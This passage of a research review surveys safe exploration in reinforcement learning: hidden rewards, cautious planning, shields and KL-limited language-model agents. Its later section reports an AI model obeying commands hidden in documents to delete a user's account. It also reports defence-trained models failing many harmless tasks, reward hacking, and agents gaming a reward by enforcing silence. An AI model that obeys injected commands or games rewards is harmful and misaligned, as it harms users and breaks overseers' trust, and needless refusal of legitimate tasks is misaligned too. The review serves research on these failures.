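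In the first experiment, the robot could see its reward at any step by taking a penalty of 0.2. A robot with a reward model soon stopped doing this and came close to the best possible score. Robots that treated hidden rewards as zero or discarded them did worse.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling write that the robot that treated hidden rewards as zeros asked for monitoring all the time, while the one that discarded them asked only when watering. This is the reverse of the gridworld results and doesn't fit their scores. Asking at every step loses 20 points per episode, while asking only when watering loses about 4, because there are about 21 useful waterings. Yet the robot using zeros scored 14.3 on their measure of performance over all of training, compared with 20.0 for the reward model and about −1 for the robot that discarded hidden rewards. The two labels may be swapped in the paper.

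The reward model's success may not last, either. In an earlier version of the paper, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) report that performance fell after about six million steps and the robot started accepting a penalty for monitoring again. They suspect plasticity loss, in which a network gradually becomes less able to learn.

### A room watched on one side

In the second experiment, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of the room and could not ask to see the others. This case is unsolvable because the robot would have had the same experience if watering plants on the right were harmful.

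Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained the reward model only on the left half, but the robot using it watered plants properly on both sides and earned similar rewards on each. The robot that treated hidden rewards as zero neglected the plants on the right. The robot that discarded hidden rewards watered some of those plants but avoided the ones near the walls.

The reward model succeeded because a plant on the right looks like a plant on the left and has the same reward. The robot had no way to check that the rewards were the same, so it guessed, and the guess happened to be correct.

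### Cacti on the unwatched side

In the third experiment, the same kind of guess was wrong. The left half contained four ordinary plants, and the right half contained four more plants and four cacti. Watering a cactus carried a penalty of 1, but the robot never saw it. The robot received each plant's type as three numbers, [1, 1, 0] for an ordinary plant and [0, 1, 1] for a cactus, yet it watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants.

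Mohammedalamen and Bowling call this overgeneralisation and measure it with a ratio:

(average squared error on hidden rewards) / (average squared error on visible rewards).

A ratio near 1 means the reward model works as well where the agent sees no rewards as where it sees them. The ratio was 1.004 in the half-watched room and about 2 billion in the room with cacti.

The second figure is a poor measure of how badly the robot behaved, because the error on visible rewards is almost zero by the end of training and dividing by it produces an enormous number. Suppose the error on hidden rewards stays at 0.1 while the error on visible rewards falls from 10^(−4) to 10^(−10). The ratio then rises from a thousand to a billion, although the robot waters just as many cacti. Mohammedalamen and Bowling's margin of error for the ratio is also more than 30,000 times the ratio itself. The number of cacti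 watered is a better measure. Neither measure would help a robot in a real home, because both require someone to know the hidden rewards.

### A garden with unfamiliar plants

To make the robot more cautious, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models and used the k-of-N rule to plan for the models that predict the lowest rewards. They tested this in a fourth room, the botanical garden. The watched and unwatched halves each contained four ordinary plants and four cacti. The unwatched half also contained four plants of types the robot had never been rewarded or punished for watering.

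The table gives the average number of waterings per episode over 30 runs. In the 10-of-10 setting, the agent plans for the average of the models, without pessimism.

| Type of plant | Single reward model | 10-of-10 | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, watched half | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Ordinary, unwatched half | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| New type [1, 0, 0] | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
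| New type [1, 1, 1] | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| New type [0, 1, 0] | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| New types [0, 0, 1] and [1, 0, 1] | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the main result, the robust policies watered the type [1, 0, 0] about a fifth as often as the single reward model did. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that the single model treats this type as a "super-plant" because its code is the exact opposite of a cactus's.

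The size of this reduction is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the single model's average of 4.01 waterings runs from 0.81 to 8.02, probably because some networks water this type constantly and others hardly at all. The 1-of-10 policy would water it 93% as often as the single model if the single model's true average were 0.81, but only 9% as often if it were 8.02. The paper gives an interval of 0.19 to 0.20 for the ratio, which is too narrow to include this uncertainty.

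Most of the reduction also comes from averaging many models rather than from pessimism. Moving from one model to the ensemble average (10-of-10) removes 2.78 waterings, and moving from 10-of-10 to 1-of-10 removes another 0.48. The second reduction is smaller but better established, since the intervals for 10-of-10 (1.10 to 1.37) and 1-of-10 (0.69 to 0.80) don't overlap. However, the 1-of-10 policy also waters ordinary plants about 12% less often than the 10-of-10 policy does.

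The pseudocode in the paper's appendix also differs from the original k-of-N rule. It averages the lowest k of N predicted rewards in each state, whereas the original rule finds the k models under which the whole policy does worst. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, they tested something close to the simpler rule missing from the image experiments. There is still no direct comparison between the two rules.

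### The missing test

Mohammedalamen and Bowling found the failure in a room where the cacti were only on the unwatched side, but they report results for the robust method only from another room, where the robot could learn from experience that watering cacti is bad. Their experiments therefore do not show whether the method would have prevented the original failure.

The garden results give some reason for doubt. Even with the single reward model, the robot hardly ever watered four of the five new plant types. Three of these four have a 1 in the third position, as a cactus does, so the robot may have avoided them because it had seen penalties for watering cacti, a protection that a robot lacks if it has never seen those penalties.

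The networks might also make similar predictions about cacti. The robot sees five cells in every direction, so from the middle of the room it can see cacti on the far side while it earns normal rewards on the near side. All 500 networks would learn that a cactus in view makes no difference to the reward. Their predictions about watering one might still differ, in which case pessimism would help. The experiment would take fairly little compute, since training the 500 networks for the garden took about 83 hours on part of a graphics processor.

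### Why optimism fails when rewards are hidden

Other researchers have studied how an agent should seek out hidden rewards in environments small enough for it to store its estimates in a table. Exploration is usually encouraged through optimism, where the agent assumes that untried actions will bring high rewards. This method relies on the agent seeing lower rewards than it expected in order to correct its estimates.

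Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, show how optimistic exploration can fail in a corridor with a small coin near the agent and a large coin at the far end. The agent can see what a coin is worth only if it first presses a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent expects both coins to be excellent, so it takes the nearer one and skips the button. Because it doesn't see the reward, it never corrects its estimate and keeps taking the small coin.

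One solution is to keep exploration separate from estimates of reward. The agent finds the action it has tried least often in any state and divides the logarithm of the elapsed time by the number of tries. If the result is above a threshold, the agent goes to that state and tries the action. Otherwise, it takes the action it currently estimates to be best. It learns how to reach each state from its own movements, which it can always observe. In tests with several worlds and monitors, this was the only one of six agents to find the best policy in the vast majority of runs in every test.

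The method suits a simulator better than a home because, with a threshold of 1, the agent aims to try every action in every state about 14 times in its first million steps, including any that lead into the toxic clouds in one of the test worlds. The proof of convergence also assumes that the agent can recover from every error.

### Assuming the worst of what stays hidden

If an agent can never see some rewards, it also needs to know when to stop looking for them. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent with three choices. One leads to a snake, another to some gold bars, and the third to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The agent can never see the result of the third choice. It tries that choice enough times to be confident that the result is never visible, then assumes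 the worst and takes the gold.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Keep a running average of every reward seen and a record of where each action has led.
2. Before each episode, decide whether to observe or to optimise. The number of observing episodes grows with the logarithm of the total. With base 2, for example, there are about 10 in the first 1,000 episodes and 20 in the first million.
3. In an observing episode, seek out actions whose environment reward has never been visible. After n failed attempts to see a reward, the agent's upper estimate of the chance of seeing it next time is 1 − e^(−c/n), where c is a constant. With c = 3, this is 95% after one attempt, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred.
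4. In an optimising episode, plan using the averages, with a bonus for whatever the agent has tried less often. If an action's environment reward has never been visible, use the lowest possible reward instead.

The observing episodes are needed because an agent that always assumed the worst would avoid some actions whose rewards it could have seen by trying harder.

Kazemipour and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the agent comes within ε of the best worst-case policy on all but a limited number of steps. That policy is the one that would be optimal if every permanently hidden reward were as low as possible. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of exceptions is at most

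|S||A|H / (ε³(1 − γ)⁵ρ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the maximum length of an episode and ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. If a monitor shows rewards 5% of the time instead of always, the bound is 20 times as large. Kazemipour and colleagues proved for a simpler problem that this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable. The bound itself is very loose, since with γ = 0.99 the factor involving γ is already ten billion. It also allows the agent to make serious mistakes during the exceptional steps, such as finding the snake by walking into it.

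In Kazemipour and colleagues' main test, some cells had a reward of −10 that the agent could never see. The new algorithm learned to avoid these cells and reach the treasure, even when the monitor showed the other rewards only 5% of the time. The 2024 algorithm kept visiting the hidden cells because it never revised its random initial estimates for them. Kazemipour and colleagues acknowledge that pessimistic initial estimates would have fixed this in the long run. The new algorithm needed 30% fewer steps when it was given a model of the monitor in advance. Across 48 benchmarks, it outperformed the 2024 algorithm on 43 and matched it on the other five.

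The hidden cells in the main test were exactly as bad as the agent assumed, so it lost nothing by being pessimistic. In the plant-watering rooms, pessimism would make it less useful. The algorithm couldn't run there because it has to count visits to each state, but its rule for hidden rewards can still be applied. Every action on the unwatched side, even standing still, would count as losing 1. The robot would therefore stay on the watched side, which would protect the cacti but leave half the ordinary plants dry.

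| Room | Reward model carries over what it learned | Agent assumes the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Plants on both sides | Waters all the plants | Neglects the plants on the right |
| Cacti on the right only | Waters all the plants and the cacti | Neglects the plants on the right and spares the cacti |

The robot cannot learn which approach is right from watched experience, because the same experience fits a world where the unwatched plants need water and one where water harms them. An ensemble with the k-of-N rule is a compromise, because pessimism changes its behaviour only where its networks disagree. Moving one cactus to the watched side would also let the robot learn about the penalty, but this works only for plants the owner already knows to be a problem.

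## Experiments in which the hidden danger lies in how the world behaves

The plant-watering robot could always observe where its movements took it, but not always whether they were good. Another line of research studies the opposite problem. The designers tell the agent that hitting an obstacle is bad, but not how slippery the floor is, how strong gravity is or what another agent will do. On snow, such a car would be told to stay on the road but would have to learn how far it now slides.

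Much of this work uses constrained MDPs, which have a stated cost alongside the reward, and its supporters see this as a strength. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) argue that keeping cost separate from reward stops an agent from earning a high reward through harmful behaviour. Reward alone can hide such behaviour. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent trained without a shield in a gridworld with lava learned to earn a reasonable reward but broke the safety rule throughout training. A stated cost also lets researchers count failures in unfamiliar conditions, where Mohammedalamen and colleagues had to judge caution by eye, and, under some assumptions, prove a limit on how often failures happen.

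### Practising in many cars before driving a new one

In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) tried to make agents behave like a driver in an unfamiliar rental car, who starts slowly and takes wide turns, then relaxes after a few minutes. Their method, CARL, first trains the agent in simulated worlds that differ in some hidden way, such as the width of the car. The agent then keeps learning in a new world, usually outside the range it practised in, where a crash ends the episode.

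During practice, the agent trains an ensemble of dynamics models, which predict the next state from the current state and action. Nobody tells the agent which car it is driving, so the predictions have to cover what cars of many widths might do. To choose an action, the agent simulates many sequences of actions, takes the first action of the best sequence, and plans again from the state it reaches.

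An ordinary planner ranks the sequences by their average predicted reward. Zhang and colleagues tried two cautious alternatives. One averages only the worst half of the simulated outcomes, like CVaR at the 50% level. The other subtracts a penalty based on the share of models that predict a catastrophe at each step. If three of five models predict that the car will touch the edge of the road at one step, and one of five predicts it at the next, the shares add up to 0.8, and a weight of 50 makes the penalty 40. This version needs practice data with labelled catastrophic states.

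The cars used in training were 0.05 to 0.1 units wide, and the widest test car was 0.2. Only the agent with the catastrophe penalty got the widest car round the corner. In a test with a slightly narrower car, this agent drove more slowly and took a wider turn, while an agent with identical models but no penalty clipped the corner.

Averaging the worst half, the version that needed no labels, did much worse. On a simulated running robot with a disabled front foot, it earned a reward of only 750, compared with nearly 1,200 for ordinary planning and about 1,400 for the catastrophe penalty. With a robot hand rotating two balls, it led to more drops than ordinary planning. Labelled catastrophes helped in all four tasks, but general pessimism about reward did not reliably produce caution in them.

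Even the better version earned slightly less than its rivals in familiar conditions on two of the tasks. When the task was to balance a pole about twice as long as any in training, nearly every method failed in every episode, and CARL only delayed the failure. Its caution also depends on which features of the training worlds the designers vary. If an agent had trained with a single width, its predictions about width would have shown little uncertainty.

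### Estimating friction on the move

In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025), gravity, friction, damping, mass and inertia change from one episode to the next. The agent cannot observe them directly, so it works out how its current environment behaves as it moves.

The agent predicts the next state with a weighted sum of the outputs of a few networks, which the researchers trained beforehand on 1,000 recorded episodes. It picks the weights that best fit its recent movements. If one network described tarmac and another described ice, each would get a weight of roughly one half on a half-slippery road, although real networks need not each match a single surface. Finding new weights takes little computation, so the agent can adapt without retraining. The policy also receives the weights as a description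 of current conditions.

A shield then uses the predictions to filter actions:

1. If the robot is far enough from every hazard, let the policy act freely.
2. Otherwise, sample several actions from the policy and predict the next state for each.
3. Work out how much clearance each action would leave beyond the minimum safe distance, then subtract a margin for prediction error.
4. Pick at random from the highest-scoring actions that still have clearance left. If there are none, take the sampled action with the best score.

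The margin comes from conformal prediction, a way of turning past errors into a bound on the next one. Suppose the agent has recorded 100 errors and accepts a 2% chance of exceeding the bound. It uses the 99th smallest error as the bound. If the next error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, it will exceed this bound less than 2% of the time, whatever the distribution of the errors. This condition fails for a moving robot because its situation keeps changing, so Kwon and colleagues use an adaptive version that adjusts the bound as new errors arrive.

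The shield subtracts twice the bound from the predicted clearance, because the predicted positions of both the robot and the obstacle may be wrong. If an action would leave 10 cm of clearance and the bound is 4 cm, 2 cm remain and the shield allows the action. If the bound rises to 6 cm, the shield blocks it. A robot whose predictions get worse on a slippery floor therefore keeps further from obstacles, even without a rule for slippery floors.

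The agent lacks this margin when conditions are newest, because it spends the first 100 steps of every episode collecting errors without applying the bound. A car that had just reached snow would drive its first 100 steps there without the margin.

Kwon and colleagues proved that if prediction errors exceed the bound on at most a share δ of steps, the long-run share of harmful steps is at most

δ + ε(1 − δ),

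where ε is the share of steps on which no action passes the check. With δ = 2% and ε = 5%, the limit is 6.9%. This is a weak guarantee for these tasks, because RCPO, an established algorithm with no shield, caused harm on only 0.6% to 2.5% of steps.

The experiments used two simulated robots that had to reach a goal, press a button, push an object or circle within a boundary. In training, each hidden parameter was between 0.3 and 1.7 times its normal value. The tests used values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5 times normal, and most also added hazards. Kwon and colleagues compared their method with six safe-learning algorithms that received the true parameters as input. For the simpler robot, changing the parameters from episode to episode still more than doubled these algorithms' total cost, from 18.0 to 38.4.

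The full method of Kwon and colleagues uses both the shield and a training penalty on actions with high expected cost. In tests under unfamiliar conditions, which they report only as plots, it combined high reward with low cost on all the tasks. Two of the competing methods, CPO and Saute, also kept costs low but earned less reward. The figures for training conditions are less consistent. The ranges below cover four settings for the number of actions the shield samples.

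| Task | Harmful steps, simpler robot: RCPO | Full method | Harmful steps, car robot: RCPO | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 2.50% | 1.96–2.34% | 2.23% | 1.84–2.65% |
| Button | 1.69% | 1.58–2.43% | 1.89% | 1.52–1.99% |
| Push | 0.63% | 0.51–0.90% | 0.60% | 0.50–0.86% |
| Circle | 2.47% | 1.38–2.16% | 1.58% | 1.28–1.88% |

The full method had a lower rate of harmful steps than RCPO in 19 of the 32 combinations of robot, task and setting. Kwon and colleagues attribute the uneven results to prediction errors and to randomness in the actions the shield samples. The largest gain came with a different base algorithm, PPO-Lag, on the simpler robot's circling task, where the rate fell from 13.4% to between 2.0% and 4.3%. But the training penalty alone cut the rate to 2.15%, so the shield seems to have added little there.

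### From uncertain probabilities to blocked actions

Kwon's shield usually looks only one or two steps ahead. In a world small enough to list every state, a shield can calculate the risk over a much longer period, but it needs the probability of each transition. An agent that has to estimate these probabilities can keep an interval for each one instead of a single number.

Suppose a car has braked on a new surface ten times without skidding. The formula adopted in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 0 to 31% for the probability of a skid. After 100 attempts without a skid, the top of the interval falls to 3.6%, and after 1,000 to about 0.4%. A robust shield uses the top of the interval as the risk, so with a 5% limit it blocks braking after ten attempts and allows it after 100.

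An optimistic shield uses the lower end of the interval instead. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an action with a 10% to 30% chance of leading to an unsafe state, when the designer permits at most 20%. The robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic one allows it.

Brorholt and colleagues build the shield while the agent learns. The agent starts with information about which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. Every 1,000 episodes, it updates its intervals for these probabilities and rebuilds the shield. For each action, the shield uses the worst probabilities within the intervals to calculate the chance of staying safe for the next 100 steps if the agent then acts as safely as it can. It allows actions for which this chance is at least 95%. If no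 action qualifies, it allows those whose chance is within one percentage point of the highest.

The difference was largest in two of the five worlds. At a crossroads between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, an agent trained without a shield learned a policy that was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes. The learned shield reduced this to 0.0%, but the average reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. In a world where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, the learned shield reduced unsafe episodes from 99.2% to about 4%. A shield given the true probabilities was no safer, at 4.5%, but the agent earned 19.86 with it, compared with 8.27 with the learned shield.

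These results depend on how far ahead the shield looks. Each road at the crossroads takes 100 steps. When the shield looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, the agent took the risky road and was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes, the same as with no shield.

Brorholt's shield also ignores the risk that an agent has already taken, so a series of acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues address this with a risk budget. Suppose the agent is allowed at most a 5% chance of breaking the safety rule from now on, and an action leads to either an icy bend or a clear road. The agent allots a budget of 30% to the bend and 1% to the clear road. If the chance of reaching the bend is between 10% and 20%, the worst-case risk is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 1% = 6.8%, so the shield rejects this plan. If more data narrow the interval to between 10% and 12%, the worst-case risk falls to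 about 4.5% and the plan is acceptable.

Every policy this shield allows provably meets the safety limit, provided the intervals contain the true probabilities. The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a gridworld with bombs, and Pacman. When data were scarce, shields that used single best estimates of the probabilities often missed the required level of safety. The robust shields met it, but the agents earned less reward until more data arrived. In one version of Pacman, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no robust shield could meet the requirement.

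Without further assumptions, intervals also cannot rule out an event that has never happened, such as a skid, however many trips pass without one. When the possible transitions are unknown, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume that no transition is rarer than some known minimum. If the minimum is 1%, an action has to produce the same outcome 368 times in a row before a 95% interval rules out all others. A danger that occurs once in 10,000 attempts would violate this assumption.

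When the uncertainty is about another agent, a designer can avoid estimating probabilities by treating that agent as an adversary. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* includes a shield that does this and blocks any action the other agent could exploit, so the learner doesn't have to get caught to learn how to escape.

### Stuck on the known route

A robust shield can keep an agent on a bad route because the agent has a lot of data on it. Suppose a car has taken one road 3,000 times and skidded on 240 of those trips, so the interval for its risk is about 7% to 9%. It has taken another road only ten times and never skidded, which gives an interval of 0 to 31%. Neither road meets a 5% limit in the worst case, so the shield chooses the first road, which has the lower worst case. The second road may be far safer, but the car no longer uses it, so the interval for that road never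 narrows.

Brorholt and colleagues found that robust shields did not produce safer policies in a world where an aircraft has to avoid another plane. With the default one, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe. The agent had found an imperfect route early on, and the shield then kept it on that route because other routes looked worse for lack of data. More frequent updates led to more unsafe episodes, with 12.9% unsafe when the agent rebuilt its shield every 250 episodes and 7.0% when it did so every 2,000. An early rebuild probably commits the agent to a route before it has seen many others.

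To fix this, they let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of steps and choose at random from all its actions. In two of the worlds, agents that couldn't ignore the shield missed better routes. But over 100 steps, the agent takes about five random, unshielded actions, which would be hard to accept in a real car on ice. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid the problem by trying every action in every state in a simulator beforehand, but the simulator must behave like the real world.

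Wendl and colleagues' agent, SOOPER, explores without switching off its protection. It starts with a conservative policy from a simulator or recorded data. Before each action, it adds the cost so far in the episode to a forecast of the cost of taking that action and then following the conservative policy. The forecast includes a penalty wherever an ensemble of dynamics models disagrees. If the total reaches a set budget, the conservative policy takes over. For example, if the budget is 20, the cost so far is 8 and the forecast before the penalty is 9, the agent continues with a penalty of 2 (a total of 19) but hands over control with a penalty of 4 (a total of 21).

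When the agent plans in its learned model, it gets a bonus for the same disagreement. It therefore seeks out unfamiliar situations, but only while it predicts it can retreat from them without exceeding the cost limit. What it learns there makes its forecasts less pessimistic, so it can explore further next time. Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the agent stays within the cost limit in every episode and its average regret goes to zero.

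SOOPER was also tested on a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres to reach a goal. Over five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of the conservative policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout training. This is better evidence than a simulation because the real car had delays and randomness that its simulator only approximated.

The proof assumes that the conservative policy is safe in the real world wherever the agent hands control to it. That policy plays the same role as the mentor in Plaut's theorems and has the same weakness. If it came from a simulator without snow, it might not be able to recover from a slide.

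### Harm that the designers defined

In each of these studies, the researchers decided what counted as harm before the agent started:

| Study | Harm the researchers specified | What the agent had to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Touching the road's edge, dropping a ball, a fallen pole, a robot's head on the floor | Effects of car width, ball size, pole length or a disabled joint |
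| Kwon and colleagues | Coming too close to an obstacle or leaving a permitted region | Effects of gravity, friction, damping, mass and inertia |
| Brorholt and colleagues | A list of unsafe states | Transition probabilities |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | A rule written in formal logic | Transition probabilities and sometimes which transitions exist |
| Wendl and colleagues | A cost function and a budget | How states change after each action |

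CARL comes closest to an exception, because a wide car touches the edge of the road from positions that were safe for every car during practice. The agent had to treat those positions as catastrophic too. But it had already seen many labelled examples of cars touching the edge, so only the position of the danger was new.

The k-of-N method has the opposite gap, since it treats only the rewards as uncertain. None of the studies in the table tests whether an agent would avoid a danger that nobody had specified. If a live power cable lay across the road and the cost function covered only collisions with listed obstacles, a shielded car could estimate the friction perfectly, drive over the cable and record a cost of zero.

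## Evidence from language-model agents

The gridworld and driving agents learned only from their small environments. An agent built on a large language model starts with knowledge from a vast amount of human writing, so it might recognise a live cable across the road as dangerous even if no cost function covers cables. It takes in instructions, screens or camera images and acts by calling tools that send emails, delete files or move a robot arm. Its developers first train it to predict text, then usually fine-tune it with reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning theory explains its failures.

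### Is agent safety a reinforcement learning problem?

In *AI Agent Safety is a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2026), McLean and colleagues argue that the failures of deployed language-model agents are instances of problems that reinforcement learning formalised long ago. These agents receive observations and feedback, pursue long-term objectives and take actions with delayed consequences, which is how reinforcement learning defines its problem. McLean and colleagues conclude that the field's safety research offers tools to diagnose and address these failures, and they expect deployed agents to expose gaps in its theory and benchmarks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly describes language models trained with reinforcement learning as having old problems, such as reward hacking, where a model earns reward in ways its designers didn't intend, as well as new ones,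 such as agreeing with a user who is wrong.

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that developers are training agents to solve the wrong problem. A model can learn to refuse to write harmful text because such text is harmful whoever asked for it, but whether deleting an account is harmful depends on what the user authorised. In their definition, an action oversteps if it uses any authority the user did not grant. The text the model sees does not include the authority the user granted, so they conclude that no training on inputs and outputs can make the model stay within it.

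In one earlier study, developers trained a model to reject commands that attackers hide in documents. The model still followed a hidden command to delete a user's account as part of "QA testing", and it complied with 78% of such attacks. The same model without the defence training refused to delete the account. Defended models also failed at the first step of 47–77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the base model. In another earlier study, models with no defence training used only the authority they needed on fewer than 15% of requests. Broad tools often require fewer details, such as a folder name, which makes them easier to use.

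Li and Zhao propose a separate program that would hold the user's permissions and check each action against them. It would then allow the action, narrow it or refer it to a person.

An example supports their argument about missing information. Suppose users have authorised only 90% of the deletions requested in a certain form of words. A model given only the words has to treat all these requests alike, however much data it trains on. But reinforcement learning can already describe the permission as a hidden part of the state, like the tiger's location, that the agent can ask about. Li and Zhao's permission checker is also a kind of shield. The two papers therefore disagree less about how to describe the problem than about whether better training can solve it.

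Li and Zhao's example counts against their strongest claim about training. The base model refused to delete the account, so its training must have given it some useful judgement, and the defence training then damaged that judgement.

Limiting an agent's permissions also doesn't prevent every harm. If a user tells a robot to close a microwave, the robot has permission to close it even when a cat is in the way. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) argues more generally that restricting an agent's access limits what it can do but doesn't check whether its actions suit the task. The paper treats model training and authorisation as complementary.

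### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers commonly limit the side effects of reinforcement learning by penalising a language model for moving away from its base policy, the text predictor they started with. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes the ratio of the agent's probability of an action to the base policy's, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the agent's actions. If the agent always takes an action that the base policy takes one time in 1,000, that step adds ln 1,000, or about 6.9 units (nats). The divergence is infinite if the agent sometimes takes an action that the base policy never takes.

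Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that this protection is unreliable if the base policy only predicts what a trusted person would do. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor can't rule out actions that the person would never take. Suppose the person would never disable a smoke alarm, but the predictor, for lack of data, gives this a probability of 1%. An agent that matches the predictor disables the alarm 1% of the time, so its divergence from the predictor is zero, but its divergence from the person is infinite. An agent that always disables the alarm adds only 4.6 nats to its divergence from the predictor.

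The main theorem uses the same technique as the safety proofs for Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent and Golden Handcuffs, but here it reveals a problem for the designer. For every model of the trusted person, the predictor's hypotheses also include an altered copy that behaves identically until some unprecedented event, then switches to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. If the alteration takes Δ extra bits to describe, the predictor assigns the copies a total probability of at least 2^(−Δ).

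With Δ = 20, an agent can adopt the reward-seeking policy using about 14 nats (20 × ln 2). It uses this amount only once, however long it goes on acting. Δ includes the length of the event's description, so the agent needs fewer nats when the event is simpler.

More data from the trusted person helps very little. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They give the example of self-driving car developers, who have enormous datasets but keep encountering unprecedented road conditions.

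Another experiment used Mixtral, an open language model. The agent wrote a teacher's side of a conversation and the original model wrote the student's. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on another model's rating of how positive the reply was. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and the agent could use a total of 10 or 20 nats.

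The agents learned to say nothing because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and silent exchanges are short. Suppose an ordinary exchange takes 40 tokens and earns 0.9, while a silent one takes 8 tokens and earns 0.5. In 240 tokens, six ordinary exchanges earn a total of 5.4, while 30 silent ones earn 15.

With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of the budget early to establish a pattern of silence. The base model then predicted more silence, so continuing it added almost nothing to the divergence. With 10 nats, the agent was only moderately successful at keeping the conversation silent. Silence was no less common in longer conversations with the same budget. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts and chose the base model's teacher over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

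A behaviour within 10 nats of the base model can be as rare as one in 22,000 under that model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was further from real human behaviour than from the base model's prediction of human behaviour.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that reinforcement learning can amplify a simple behaviour that a predictor has failed to rule out. But no unprecedented event triggered the change. The theory also relies on high-reward policies being simple, whereas silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

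Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic predictor that keeps several plausible models of how a trusted person would act and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. The agent asks for help with the remaining probability. Suppose one model predicts that the person would brake with probability 0.9 and accelerate with probability 0.1, and another predicts the reverse. Each action then gets 0.1, and the agent asks for help with probability 0.8. If the models agree, it does not ask for help.

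If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, the pessimistic predictor assigns zero probability to anything the person would never do. Any agent with a finite divergence from that predictor must also avoid those actions. The probability of asking falls over time, in the sense that the sum of its cubes is finite. A probability of 1/√t at step t meets this condition and would lead the agent to ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps.

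Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation to this predictor. An ensemble might help, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

### Reward models that share mistakes

Developers have used ensembles for a related purpose in language-model training, to reduce over-optimisation. The reward in this training often comes from a model trained on people's preferences between responses. Over-optimisation occurs when the language model optimises this reward so hard that its score keeps rising while the quality of its responses falls.

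Coste and colleagues trained several reward models and combined their scores in three ways (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023). Suppose four models score a response 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The mean is 0.7, while worst-case scoring takes the lowest score, 0.2. Uncertainty weighting subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, which gives 0.53 if the multiple is 2. Worst-case scoring resembles *k*-of-*N* with *k* = 1, but applies to one response instead of a whole policy. It prevents over-optimisation as long as at least one model does not overestimate the true reward.

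Early results with ensembles of reward models were encouraging. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall in quality with a single reward model and found that an ensemble of three reduced this overoptimisation. One network with three separate output layers did about as well. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used worst-case scoring and uncertainty weighting as baselines for a newer method.

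More recent work concentrates on mistakes that all the models share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse J reward models whose errors are equally large and have an average correlation of ρ. Averaging their scores reduces the variance of the error only as much as

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models would. With ρ = 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth just under two.

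As in the digit task, the scores alone can't reveal an error that every model shares. If all the models overrate flattery by the same amount, their scores are the same as if flattery really were that good, and even the lowest score is too high. Searching for high scores makes the problem worse. When a developer generates K responses and keeps the one with the highest average score, Afrin and Shihab's limit on how much that score overstates quality grows with √(log K), so it doubles when K goes from 10 to 10,000.

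Afrin and Shihab cite two earlier findings that fit this analysis. Eisenstein and others (2023) found that failures shared by every member of an ensemble remained exploitable, and that ensembles worked better when their members already differed before reward-model training. Gleave and Irving (2022) found that an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors, and that using it to choose training examples worked no better than choosing them at random.

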